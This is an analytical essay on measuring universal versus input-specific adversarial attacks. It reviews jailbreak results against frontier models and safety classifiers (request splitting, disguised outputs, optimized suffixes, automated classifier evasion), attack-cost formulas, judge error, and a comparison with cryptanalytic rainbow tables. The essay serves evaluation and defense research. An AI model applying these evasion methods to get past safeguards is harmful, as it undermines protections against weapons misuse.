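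The costs of $58 and $278 are FAR.AI's spending on each model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. The $58 figure is the average cost of a template that works in at least one domain, and no template was universal in biology on Grok 4.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, incorrectly states that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain.

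The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound that is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't show which is harder to attack. If none of 1,000 random templates works, the share that would work is probably below 0.3%, but this applies only to templates built from the same blocks. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies. They expect such attacks to do better against the most robust models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks.

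The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low because the automated judges used by Timm and colleagues missed many successful attacks. To count as a success, a reply had to comply with the request, be relevant to it and contain enough of the harmful details on a checklist. When checked against human judgments of 600 replies, the automated judges missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If these error rates were the same for every template, a template that actually worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, below the 75% threshold.

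### More domains, fewer jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues also counted the domains in which each jailbreak worked. Requiring a jailbreak to work in two or three domains instead of one can't increase how many qualify, and how fast the count falls as domains are added directly measures how universality limits the number of working attacks.

Jailbreaks from random search tended to work in a single domain. The expert's jailbreaks were more likely to work in several, and substantially more of them worked in three or more. According to Gleave, the most general templates worked in four domains, so none of the 63 random templates that worked in at least one domain on Grok 4.5 worked in all five.

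The zero is due to biology, where neither search found a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5. Its predecessor, Grok 4.3, had ten in that domain among the expert's templates, while the numbers in the other four domains were similar or lower. Gleave explains that developers began with biological misuse, partly because of their voluntary commitments, and that harmful requests are easier to separate from legitimate ones in biology than in chemistry. The fall to zero thus reflects stronger safeguards in biology, and a single template might have worked in all five domains if developers had defended biology only as well as the other four.

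The expert's templates were more successful and more general than the random ones, although the expert didn't design them for a particular model or domain. As with optimized suffixes, a better search can improve both strength and universality. The tradeoff appears when the same search has to meet a stricter requirement.

### Six questions or all eight

Anthropic's tests of its own safeguards measured a similar tradeoff within a single field. Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are separate models that monitor a chatbot's conversations and block harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the original design and three newer ones by paying outside red-teamers for successful attacks.

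The red-teamers looked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it covered at least half as many checklist points as the answer from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions.

| System | Red-team queries | Attacks that answered at least six questions | Attacks that answered all eight |
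|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

For every 53,000 queries against the original design, the red-teamers found one attack that got answers to at least six of the eight questions. They found one that got answers to all eight for every 174,000 queries, so these attacks were about a third as common. Across all four systems, only 5 of the 21 high-risk attacks got answers to every question.

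Red-teamers estimated that the four complete attacks on the original design took an average of 27 hours to find. That design checked requests and answers separately, so attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces or have the model answer in disguised language. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the request, which makes such disguises easier to recognize. The one complete attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find.

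The production system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming. The best attack on it took 30 hours to find and got the model to answer six or seven questions. Cunningham and colleagues consider this system the most robust of the four, but the evidence that it is better than the two-stage system is weak. If attacks on it were as common as attacks on the two-stage system, 198,000 queries would produce about 1.7 of them on average, and one or none almost half the time. Each red-teamer also learned from earlier attempts, so the queries aren't independent trials.

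The zeros in the last column depend on who did the testing. Experts outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Does a jailbroken model answer as well?

An attack can also be weak because the model complies but gives worse answers, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. Cunningham and colleagues measured it for two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a jailbreak, 49% under one attack, and 32.3% under the other. Gleave cites an earlier experiment in which researchers at ETH Zurich trained models to refuse mathematics questions and then jailbroke them. The jailbreaks lowered accuracy by up to 92%.

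Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that jailbreaks reduce performance less in more capable models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, that stood in for dangerous ones. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

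Averaged over all jailbreaks and tests, accuracy fell by 20.4 percentage points (33.1% of normal accuracy) on Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five models. It fell by 7.1 points (7.7%) on Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning. Weaker models often failed to decode a disguised request, while stronger ones could decode it and still answer the question.

Jailbreaks that added more tokens also tended to reduce the model's accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. GCG suffixes, which are short, caused almost no loss on any model. Performance fell more on tasks that required more reasoning, and in a preliminary experiment on a multi-step task, it fell by 40% on average. The small losses on multiple-choice questions may therefore understate the loss on a long project.

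A jailbreak can work on many requests with little loss in answer quality. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack developed at the UK AI Security Institute, uses only the target's responses to search for text that can be placed before any request. One search against Anthropic's deployed classifiers produced 135 such texts, and Zhu and colleagues picked one at random for each question. On Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning, accuracy fell by 2%.

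They also tested the attack with 25 harmful biology requests on three models that the classifiers protect. Between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past the classifier, and capability fell by less than 5%. Some attacks that encode the request got past it 52% to 92% of the time, but capability fell by about a third. Texts that evaded the classifier better didn't reduce accuracy more, so in this case the attacker didn't have to trade quality for evasion.

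An automated search got past classifiers from the same family that had withstood people writing prompts by hand, though the two tests may have used different versions. This limits what one can conclude from the 1,736 hours of mostly human red-teaming. Getting past the classifier doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, however, because the classifier would also let a refusal through.

### Minutes or hours to a universal jailbreak

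The UK AI Security Institute measures robustness by how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies calls this a rough metric, but it allows comparisons in which the attackers' skill stays about the same.

| Comparison | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Other harmful requests and biological misuse, on the same model | 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
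| Latest models from different companies | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The second row is the most informative about universality. On the same model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 30 times as long to find as one for other harmful requests. If the attacker searches as efficiently as possible, a template that works for both kinds of request must take at least as long to find as one for the harder kind. An average over all harmful requests would hide most of this difficulty.

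Davies attributes the improvements to deliberate investment in safeguards, not to models becoming more intelligent. In a public competition that the institute ran with the company Gray Swan, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. As of December 2025, the institute had found a jailbreak for every model it had tested.

Old templates can keep working for years or across several releases when developers don't make this investment. *Security Stress Test* (2026), another FAR.AI evaluation, found that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, so tailoring the attack to the request could raise the success rate by at most two percentage points.

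### The missing comparison with single answers

These results are hard to combine because the attackers differed in skill. FAR.AI's search chose combinations at random, while its expert, Anthropic's paid red-teamers and the institute's specialists all learned from experience. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break the best-defended models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That is consistent with FAR.AI's random search finding nothing, since its templates couldn't adapt to the models' replies.

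The thresholds also differ. A template that works on 60% of requests would be universal under Anthropic's general definition, which requires a majority, but not under FAR.AI's, which requires 75%. Six of eight questions is also 75%, but eight questions give a much less precise estimate than 72, and the two groups use different standards for an adequate answer. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models.

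Most importantly, these tests lack a matched input-specific baseline. Davies gives the time needed for a universal jailbreak but not the time needed to get one forbidden answer from the same model. Cunningham and colleagues report attacks that got answers to at least six questions, but not how many queries it took to get an answer to one. Their red-teamers were also looking for universal strategies, so even a count of single answers wouldn't show what they could have done by concentrating on one question.

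The plain requests in FAR.AI's test come closest to such a baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol answered one of the 360 requests without a jailbreak, while none of the 1,500 templates was universal on it. Grok 4.5 answered 15, which an attacker could get by asking up to ten times, while a universal jailbreak cost an average of $58. These counts are a minimum for what input-specific attacks could achieve, because nobody tailored an attack to any of the requests. The automated judges may also have misclassified GPT-5.6 Sol's single answer.

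## How to measure the tradeoff

A tester has to run tailored and universal attacks against the same system under the same rules to measure the universality gap. None of the red-team tests just described did this. The procedure below changes only the number of inputs that one attack has to work on. Most of the difficulty is in avoiding errors that exaggerate, understate or even reverse the measured gap.

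### A measurement procedure

1. Fix the model and its settings, the attacker's goal, the judge and the changes the attacker may make.
2. Collect inputs, and set some aside for the final test.
3. Divide the rest into groups of k inputs, for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, forming each larger group by merging two smaller ones. Search for one attack per group.
4. For each k, measure success at several budgets, both on the group's own inputs and on the inputs set aside.
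5. Record the offline cost of each search and the online cost of each use.

Settings belong in the first step because they can greatly change the result. When Huang and colleagues left out the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the success rate of the AutoDAN attack rose from 0% to 32%.

The two success rates in step 4 measure different things. Success on the group's own inputs shows how much an attack loses by having to serve several inputs at once. Success on new inputs shows how well it works when reused. These made-up figures show a typical pattern:

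| Inputs per attack (k) | Success on the group's own inputs | Success on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 15% |
| 4 | 75% | 35% |
| 16 | 62% | 48% |
| 64 | 56% | 53% |

An attack made for one input works well on that input and badly on others. As k grows, the two rates approach each other. If the searches are good, the best universal attack succeeds on between 53% and 56% of all inputs, so the universality gap is about 35 percentage points. To study universality across models, the tester can group models in the same way and set some aside.

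Step 4 calls for several budgets because results at a single budget can mislead. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers by accuracy under attack, and 17 of them moved at least five places in the ranking when the l2 budget was varied.

For tailored attacks, one search per input can give the whole curve of success rate against budget, if each search looks for the smallest change that works. Suppose the smallest changes that work on five pictures have sizes 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8. Tailored attacks then succeed on 40% of the pictures at a budget of 1, 60% at 2, 80% at 3 and 100% at 8.

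A universal attack needs a separate search at each budget. Since a budget is an upper limit, the tester should keep the best attack found at that budget or any smaller one, so that measured success never falls as the budget grows. In experiments by Soor and colleagues, four-token suffixes did more damage than ten-token ones, but an attacker allowed ten tokens could still use a four-token suffix.

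Forward and backward passes through the model are a better measure of computation than seconds, which depend on the hardware. *AttackBench* (2024), a framework for comparing attacks on image classifiers, limits every attack to the same number of passes. Measurements of offline computation should also include failed runs, tuning and the tests used to choose between candidates. When tuning IRIS, for example, Huang and colleagues tried five values of the constant that sets the strength of the refusal penalty.

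### Weak tailored attacks

If a universal attack beats the tailored ones under the same rules, the basic inequality implies that the search for tailored attacks failed. The same reasoning applies whenever two groups of k inputs are merged into one group of 2k. Any attack on the merged group can also be used on each of the smaller groups, so the best possible success on the groups' own inputs can't rise as k grows. Any rise in the measured curve means the search missed a better attack at the smaller k.

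The tester can correct this error by adding every universal attack to the tailored attacker's options. Suppose tailored attacks succeed on requests A and B out of five, and one universal attack succeeds on B, C and D. The measured rates are 40% for tailored attacks and 60% for the universal one. But a tailored attacker who may also use the universal attack succeeds on A, B, C and D, or 80%. The tailored attacker then leads by 20 points, as expected, instead of trailing by 20. Because the combined attacker has to run both searches, the correction helps show which attacks exist, but not which take less computation to find.

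The tailored search can also be weak without a reversal. To check, the tester can double the number of search steps, restart from different random points and try other search methods. If these changes raise the success rate, the measured tailored rate was too low, and the gap was too small unless the universal search was equally far from its limit.

### Unequal attempts and selection

A comparison is also unfair if one attack gets more attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a study in which an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded 89% of the time on Llama-2-13B, compared with 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. It produced 392 replies to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG got one reply per request. Even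 an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

They also sent 100 plain requests to Llama-2 without any jailbreak, first with fixed settings and then with varied ones. The success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The score rose because they counted the best of many varied replies. In another test, sending each plain request to Llama-2-7B 50 times produced at least one success on 83% of requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on this model with about as many attempts, though with a different judge.

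The same problem arises when a tester compares a list of 50 universal suffixes with one tailored suffix per request. To check for it, the tester can give both attackers the same number of search passes and attempts, then plot success against search passes and against attempts. The plots should also include repeating the plain request as one of the attacks.

Choosing the best attack by its score on the test inputs also inflates that score, as with the best of 50 suffixes described earlier. Using separate inputs to make attacks, choose between them and score the winner avoids this. If the attack is meant to transfer, the choice must not use results from the target model either. Scionis and colleagues chose combinations of attacks using 17 models and tested them on 13 others. The scores on the two sets differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the choice hadn't depended much on quirks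 of the first 17.

### Inputs of unequal difficulty

An average can follow a curve that no single input follows. If each attempt on a request succeeds with a fixed probability p, the probability (1 − p)ⁿ that all n attempts fail shrinks by the same factor with every attempt. Now suppose p varies between requests, with all values from 0 to 1 equally common. The average share of requests still unbroken after n attempts is

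∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

This is about 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. It declines much more slowly than for a typical request because the attack succeeds on the easy requests almost immediately, and the average then depends on the few hard ones.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data from repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the negative logarithm of the success rate after n attempts fell exponentially with n. For most models, the negative logarithm of the average success rate across requests fell as a power law, a/nᵇ, with constants a and b. They proved that such a power law appears only if enough requests have success probabilities close to zero. Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law because the attack eventually succeeded on every request.

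With b = 1, for example, the power law is a/n, which halves whenever the number of attempts doubles.

Researchers still disagree about the exact shape of the averaged curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that it is a clean power law. Others had reported that improvement becomes exponential after many attempts, and the paper attributes this change to the limited number of requests in the datasets. In any finite set, only the hardest requests eventually remain, and the average then follows their exponential curves. Extending a fitted curve far beyond the measured range is therefore unreliable.

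Averages can also hide differences between universal attacks. One attack might always work on half of the requests and never on the others, while another works half the time on every request. Both succeed 50% of the time on the first attempt, but after ten attempts per request, the first has still succeeded on only 50% of requests and the second on 99.9%. Publishing results for each input reveals this difference. The inputs should also be the same at every k, because otherwise a fall in success between k = 4 and k = 8 may only mean that the larger groups contained harder inputs.

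### Judge error

Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and f the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate is, on average,

measured rate = tα + f(1 − α).

If t and f are known, the tester can solve for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − f) / (t − f).

A judge can be equally accurate on two attacks and still bias the comparison between them. Suppose both attacks truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies to each. If it labels 90% of the first attack's successes and 30% of its failures as successes, the measured rate is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% for the second attack, the measured rate is 46%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge's errors.

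Judges make different errors on different attacks. Huang and colleagues found that the share of successes that automated judges missed was two to three times as high for IRIS as for three other attacks, partly because some of the harmful replies were in foreign languages. Judges are prone to mistake failures for successes when an attack samples many replies or uses a list of suffixes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with 6,642 human labels. The labels cover only replies that an automated judge had marked harmful, but people rated just 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong categories, but the counts fit its statement that the least harmful ratings were the most common. It proposes multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of judged successes that are real. If the measured rate is 40% and the precision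 is 50%, the corrected rate is 20%. This removes false successes but doesn't add back real ones that the judge missed. If the judge detects only 80% of real successes, the true rate in this example is 25%.

Testers can check the judges by having people label a random sample of each attack's replies without knowing which attack produced them. The sampling method affects the measured error rate. In biology, the judges that Timm and colleagues used missed 33% of the successes in a labelled sample, most of which contained equal numbers of judged successes and judged failures. A strong template produces fewer judged failures, so the judges probably miss a smaller share of its successes.

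Human labels contain errors too. Timm and colleagues had reviewers relabel the 84 replies on which people and judges had disagreed, without showing them either verdict. The reviewers reversed 18 of the original human labels.

### Distance from the best known attack

Nobody knows the best possible attack on a large network, but a tester can compare each attack with the best result from any known attack. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues did this in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* for 576 tailored attacks, which they built by recombining parts of existing ones. For each attack, they plotted the classifier's remaining accuracy against the budget. The lowest accuracy across all the attacks at each budget forms a curve called the lower envelope. They ranked each attack by the area between its curve and the envelope, where a smaller area is better.

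A made-up example with two attacks and three budgets shows the calculation:

| | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 | Total distance from envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack A | 60% | 40% | 30% | 40 points |
| Accuracy under attack B | 80% | 20% | 10% | 20 points |
| Lower envelope | 60% | 20% | 10% | 0 |

Attack B ranks higher overall, although A is better at the smallest budget.

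This avoids a problem with ranking attacks by the budget they need to reach one fixed success rate. On handwritten digits, DeepFool and a related attack lowered accuracy steeply at very small budgets but never brought it below 1%. If the ranking required accuracy below 1%, both would count as needing an infinite budget.

Sheatsley and colleagues also include computing time T in the attacker's cost:

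cost = size of the change + θT.

The constant θ sets how much a unit of time matters compared with a unit of size. With θ = 0, only size matters. Suppose a universal perturbation has size 5 and takes no online time, while a tailored one has size 1 and takes three seconds. Their combined scores are 5 and 1 + 3θ, where lower is better, so the universal perturbation wins once θ exceeds 4/3. On handwritten digits, the choice of θ changed the ranking of l0 attacks considerably but hardly affected the ranking of l-infinity attacks. Reporting size and time separately as well is therefore safer.

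Measuring the universality gap requires two envelopes, one for tailored attacks and one for universal attacks. For the tailored envelope, the tester may choose the best attack for each input, as Scionis and colleagues do. For the universal envelope, the tester must choose one perturbation for all inputs at each budget. Choosing the best of 50 universal perturbations for each input would measure the combined strength of the list rather than the strength of a single perturbation. The area between the two envelopes summarizes the gap over the range of budgets.

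The quality of an envelope depends on the attacks used to build it, and more computation doesn't guarantee a better one. Scionis and colleagues built a combination of l2 attacks that used 4,000 passes per input. On 12 of 13 new models, it came at least as close to the best known results as AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that used up to 7,566 passes.

### The cost of one universal jailbreak

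FAR.AI estimates cost in dollars, using two different measures. The simpler one, average spending per jailbreak found, gave the $58 and $278 reported earlier. The other estimates what an attacker who needs only one jailbreak would spend on average. This attacker tests each template on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise tests it on 95 more. Timm and colleagues calculate the cost as

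cost = c × [8 + 95s] × (N / W) × R.

Here c is the average price of one attempt, s is the average probability that a template passes the first test, and N is the number of templates. W is the expected number that pass both tests, so N/W is the average number of templates the attacker has to try. R corrects for similar templates.

Suppose an attempt costs two cents, 10% of templates pass the first test, and 20 out of 1,000 pass both. On average, the attacker makes 8 + 9.5 = 17.5 attempts per template and tries 50 templates, which costs $17.50 if R = 1. For chemistry requests on Grok 4.5, Timm and colleagues estimate that the short first test reduces the cost from $719 to $102.

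R is 1 if the successful templates share no distinctive building blocks, and rises as they share more. Ten equally successful templates with identical building blocks would give R = 10. R is hard to justify as part of a measure of search effort, because an attacker who tries templates in random order will find one that works just as quickly whether or not the successful ones are similar. R makes more sense as a measure of how many separate weaknesses the model has.

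If no template works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite result. Timm and colleagues replace W with the largest value still plausible. If a share q of all possible templates works, the probability that 1,000 random ones all fail is about e^(−1000q). This falls to 5% when 1000q = −ln 0.05, or about 3. They therefore set W = 3, so the attacker has to try about 333 templates on average.

The resulting bound of $14,200 applies to the average cost, so an attacker could spend less. For example, if 0.3% of templates work, an attacker has about a 10% chance of finding one within the first 35. The bound is also the same for every model, with or without the short first test. The formula should give different values for different prices and numbers of attempts, so the bound can't be an estimate based on each model's own costs.

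### When a universal attack becomes cheaper

The earlier break-even point of 25 documents for the attack on Jev compared the cost per target. Comparing the cost per success takes the success rates into account as well. Let U be the cost of finding the universal attack and C the cost of each tailored search. Let p_U and p_T be the two success rates, and n the number of targets. Ignoring the cost of using and evaluating the attacks, the average cost per success is

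- U / (n·p_U) for the universal attack
- C / p_T for tailored attacks.

The universal attack is cheaper per success when

n > (U / C) × (p_T / p_U).

Huang and colleagues ran 50 searches and chose one result as their best universal suffix, so U/C = 50. On Llama-2, the success rate is 88% for the universal suffix and 34% for individual suffixes. The threshold is therefore 50 × 34/88 = 19.3, so the universal suffix takes less compute per success for 20 or more targets.

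| Model | Tailored suffixes | Best universal suffix | Universal is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 2% | 18% | 6 targets |
| Llama-2 | 34% | 88% | 20 targets |
| Vicuna-v1.5 | 50% | 82% | 31 targets |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 92% | 100% | 47 targets |
| Mistral-v0.2 | 78% | 80% | 49 targets |

The errors described above affect these thresholds. Using the 80% that the Llama-2 suffix achieved on new requests raises the Llama-2 threshold only from 20 to 22. On Llama-3, where the tailored rate of 2% is a single success, one more would raise the threshold from 6 to 12. A better tailored search would raise it further. IRIS reached 58% on Llama-3, which would put the threshold at 162 if each search took the same effort and the universal suffix stayed at 18%.

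The calculation leaves out the 2,500 replies needed to choose the best suffix. If the attacker runs the model, these replies add modestly to the computation. At up to 1,024 tokens each, they take at most 2.6 million single-token steps, while 50 GCG searches with the usual settings score 12.8 million candidate suffixes. On a commercial model, 2,500 harmful queries could get the attacker's account suspended.

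If each use of an attack costs an amount A, the condition becomes

n > U / [ p_U(C + A)/p_T − A ],

provided that the bracket is positive. Otherwise the universal attack never becomes cheaper per success. With C = A = 1, a tailored success rate of 80% and a universal one of 30%, the bracket is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. Even if finding the universal attack cost nothing, each success would cost 1/0.3 = 3.33, compared with 2/0.8 = 2.5 for tailored attacks.

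A universal attack can take less effort per success than tailored attacks even if it is much weaker. Suppose it succeeds on 40% of targets and tailored attacks succeed on 80%. Suppose also that finding the universal attack takes 50 times as much effort as one tailored search (U/C = 50), and that applying it takes none. The two approaches then take the same effort per success at 100 targets. The comparison below is for 1,000 targets. It counts one tailored search as one unit of effort and assumes that tailored attacks work on every target that the universal attack does.

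| Strategy | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success | Targets never reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal attack only | 50 | 400 | 0.125 | 600 |
| Tailored attacks only | 1,000 | 800 | 1.25 | 200 |
| Universal first, then tailored where it fails | 650 | 800 | 0.81 | 200 |

The universal attack takes a tenth as much effort per success but never reaches 600 of the targets. It works for an attacker who wants any 400 successes, but is useless to one who wants a particular target among the 600. Reaching 400 more targets after the universal attack takes 600 tailored searches, or 1.5 searches per additional success. Evaluations therefore need to report effort per success together with the share of targets reached and the effort required to reach more.

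## Comparison with time-memory tradeoffs in cryptanalysis

Universal attacks and the time-memory tradeoffs of cryptanalysis both let an attacker do a lot of work once, store the result, and then do little work on each new target. A codebreaker who stores less data spends more time on each key, with about the same chance of finding it. By contrast, an attacker who uses one perturbation or suffix on every target accepts a lower success rate or needs a larger budget.

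### Storing chains instead of keys

Suppose a cipher has N possible keys, and a codebreaker can predict one block of text that users will encrypt, such as a row of eight blanks. Let f(K) be that block encrypted under key K and shortened to the length of a key. Computing f(K) from K is easy, but recovering K from f(K), which cryptographers call inverting the function, amounts to breaking the cipher.

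Exhaustive search tries every key, which takes up to N evaluations of f and almost no memory. Table lookup computes f for every key in advance and stores all N results, after which finding a key takes about one step. Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, described a method between these extremes. The first three steps are offline and the last two are online:

1. Choose m random starting keys.
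2. Apply f to each of them t times in a row, which gives m chains of keys.
3. Store only the first and last key of each chain, sorted by the last key, or endpoint.
4. Given the value y = f(K) for an unknown key K, check whether y is a stored endpoint. If it isn't, apply f to y and check again, up to t times.
5. When an endpoint matches, go back to the start of that chain and recompute it until it reaches y. The key just before y is the one the codebreaker wants.

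Suppose one chain runs 7 → 2 → 9 → 4 → 11. The codebreaker stores only 7 and 11. Later a user's encrypted block gives y = 9. This is not an endpoint, so the codebreaker applies f repeatedly, getting 4 and then the endpoint 11. The codebreaker then recomputes the chain from 7, gets 2 and then 9, and concludes that the key is 2.

One table can't cover all N keys, because chains merge. If two chains reach the same key, they are identical from there on. A table of m chains of length t contains about mt keys, so each step of a new chain lands on one of them with probability about mt/N. Over its t steps, the new chain lands on keys in the table about mt²/N times on average. Once mt² reaches N, new chains mostly repeat keys already in the table.

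At that size, a single table covers less than 1/t of the keys. Hellman therefore builds about t tables and shortens the encrypted block differently for each one. This changes f enough that chains in different tables can meet without merging. The costs are then:

- Memory M: t tables of m chains, or mt words, where a word holds one start and one endpoint.
- Online time T: t steps in each of t tables, or t² evaluations.
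- Offline cost: t tables of m chains with t steps each, or mt² = N evaluations.

Since mt² = N, the memory M = mt equals N/t. Multiplying T = t² by M² = N²/t² gives

TM² = N².

This ignores constant and logarithmic factors. Doubling the memory cuts the online time to a quarter.

Hellman applied the method to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's cipher at the time, which has 2⁵⁶ keys.

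| Words of memory | Online evaluations of f |
|---|---|
| 2²⁸ | 2⁵⁶, no better than exhaustive search |
| 2^37.3 | 2^37.3 |
| 2⁴⁰ | 2³² |
| 2⁴⁸ | 2¹⁶ |
| 2⁵⁶ (full table) | 1 |

In the balanced case, T and M are both about 170 billion. There are about 416,000 tables, each with 416,000 chains of 416,000 steps. At 112 bits per word, the tables fill about 2.4 terabytes. A machine that evaluates f ten billion times per second would take 83 days to build the tables, as long as it would take to try every key, but could then search them in about 17 seconds. Exhaustive search finds a key after N/2 evaluations on average, so using the tables takes less total work when there are at least three keys to find.

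Overlap within each table lowers its coverage by about 20%, so t tables contain roughly 55% of the keys and twice as many contain roughly 80%. Hellman tested this with 20 small tables on a version of DES that had only 1,024 keys. Each table covered between 6.8% and 9.1% of the keys, and together they covered 81.3%, close to the 80.7% expected if the tables were independent. Sometimes an endpoint matches even though the key isn't in that chain, but Hellman proved that these false alarms add at most 50% to the expected work.

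Hellman estimated that a $4 million machine could build the tables for DES in about a year and then find 100 keys a day for around $10 each, compared with $5,000 per key for exhaustive search. This saving depends on the price of memory. In *Time-Memory-Processor Trade-offs*, Amirazizi and Hellman (1988) showed that the usual time-memory tradeoffs have no advantage over exhaustive search when the number of keys, N, is very large. For example, if a word of memory costs as much as a processor, the money for N^(2/3) words would buy N^(2/3) processors, which could try all N keys in N^(1/3) steps, whereas a search using the tables takes N^(2/3) steps.

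### Better tables and proved limits

*Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (Oechslin, 2003) replaces the t separate tables with one large "rainbow table", in which each column uses its own version of f. Two chains merge only if they reach the same value in the same column. A search takes about t²/2 evaluations instead of t². On Windows passwords, the rainbow table needed about a seventh as many evaluations as an older variant of Hellman's tables, mainly because false alarms were rarer and took less work to rule out. These gains are constant factors, so TM² still grows as N².

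*Prism Tables* (Naor and Sieradzki, 2026) improved the relation itself to TM² = N²/log N. Someone searching a rainbow table doesn't know which column contains y, so they try each column in turn and follow the chain to its end. Nearly all of this work goes into wrong guesses. Prism tables add checkpoints at log N columns, each with a Bloom filter, a compact record of the values in that column. The filter always accepts values that are in the column and accepts other values at most half the time. A wrong guess therefore gets past about one checkpoint on average before the search drops it.

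In tests with N between about 2²⁰ and 2³², rainbow tables needed 1.92 to 2.95 times as many evaluations as prism tables of equal size. This ratio grew in proportion to log N, and at that rate it would be about 5 for 2⁵⁶ keys.

All these relations assume that f behaves like a random function. If many inputs share the same output, chains merge quickly and Hellman's tables cover few inputs. Amos Fiat and Moni Naor solved this by storing the most common outputs separately, each with an input that produces it, and making the chains skip them. Dinur and Golovnev (2025), in *Improved Time-Space Tradeoffs for 3SUM-Indexing*, explain how this leads to TM³ = N³ for any function. With T = M and N = 2⁵⁶, T is 2⁴² in the worst case, compared with 2^37.3 for a random function.

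No one knows how much further these methods can improve. Andrew Yao proved in 1990 that T times M must be at least about N. When T = M, this bound allows each to be as low as 2²⁸, while Hellman's tables need about 645 times as much of each. In *Lower Bounds on the Time/Memory Tradeoff of Function Inversion*, Chawin, Haitner and Mazor (2021) describe closing this gap as a long-standing open question and prove stronger bounds only for restricted methods. For example, if the stored data are a linear function of f, then either the memory or the online time must be close to N.

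Cryptographers know the exact curve for some other problems, including the discrete logarithm, on which many public-key systems depend. For methods that work in any mathematical group, the best possible tradeoff is MT² = N up to logarithmic factors, according to *Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* (Dinur, Keller and Marmor, 2025).

### What universal attacks share with these methods

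No published work seems to compare universal attacks with Hellman's time-memory tradeoff in detail. Guesmi and colleagues come closest by considering offline and online time budgets. Table lookup in Hellman's tradeoff corresponds to their universal extreme, and exhaustive search corresponds to their input-specific extreme.

Universal attacks also fit the formal definitions from cryptanalysis. One algorithm processes the function f and outputs stored data, called "advice", and a second algorithm receives the advice and a new challenge. For a universal suffix, f is the model, the advice is the suffix, and the challenge is the user's request. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 holds about 17 bits, so a 20-token suffix holds about 340 bits of advice. A universal perturbation for an ImageNet image has about 150,000 values. If each is a whole number from −10 to 10, the perturbation holds up to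 660,000 bits, or about 80 kilobytes.

The computation required also follows the same pattern. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey of attacks on systems that learn by trial and error, estimates that a universal perturbation takes tens to thousands of passes through the network offline and none online. One attack it describes, CopyCAT, computes a separate perturbation for each action the attacker might want to cause. As in cryptanalysis, the offline work is worthwhile only when spread over enough targets. The threshold was three keys for Hellman's method and 20 requests for the best universal suffix on Llama-2.

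Stored results can also become useless when the target changes. Many systems combine each password with a random value, called a salt, before scrambling it, so an attacker needs a separate table for each salt. Rainbow tables still work against some older systems. Naor and Sieradzki report that in January 2026 the security company Mandiant released tables that recover the 56-bit DES keys of an old Windows login protocol. Replacing a model is a less reliable defence than changing a salt, because universal attacks sometimes transfer to the new model.

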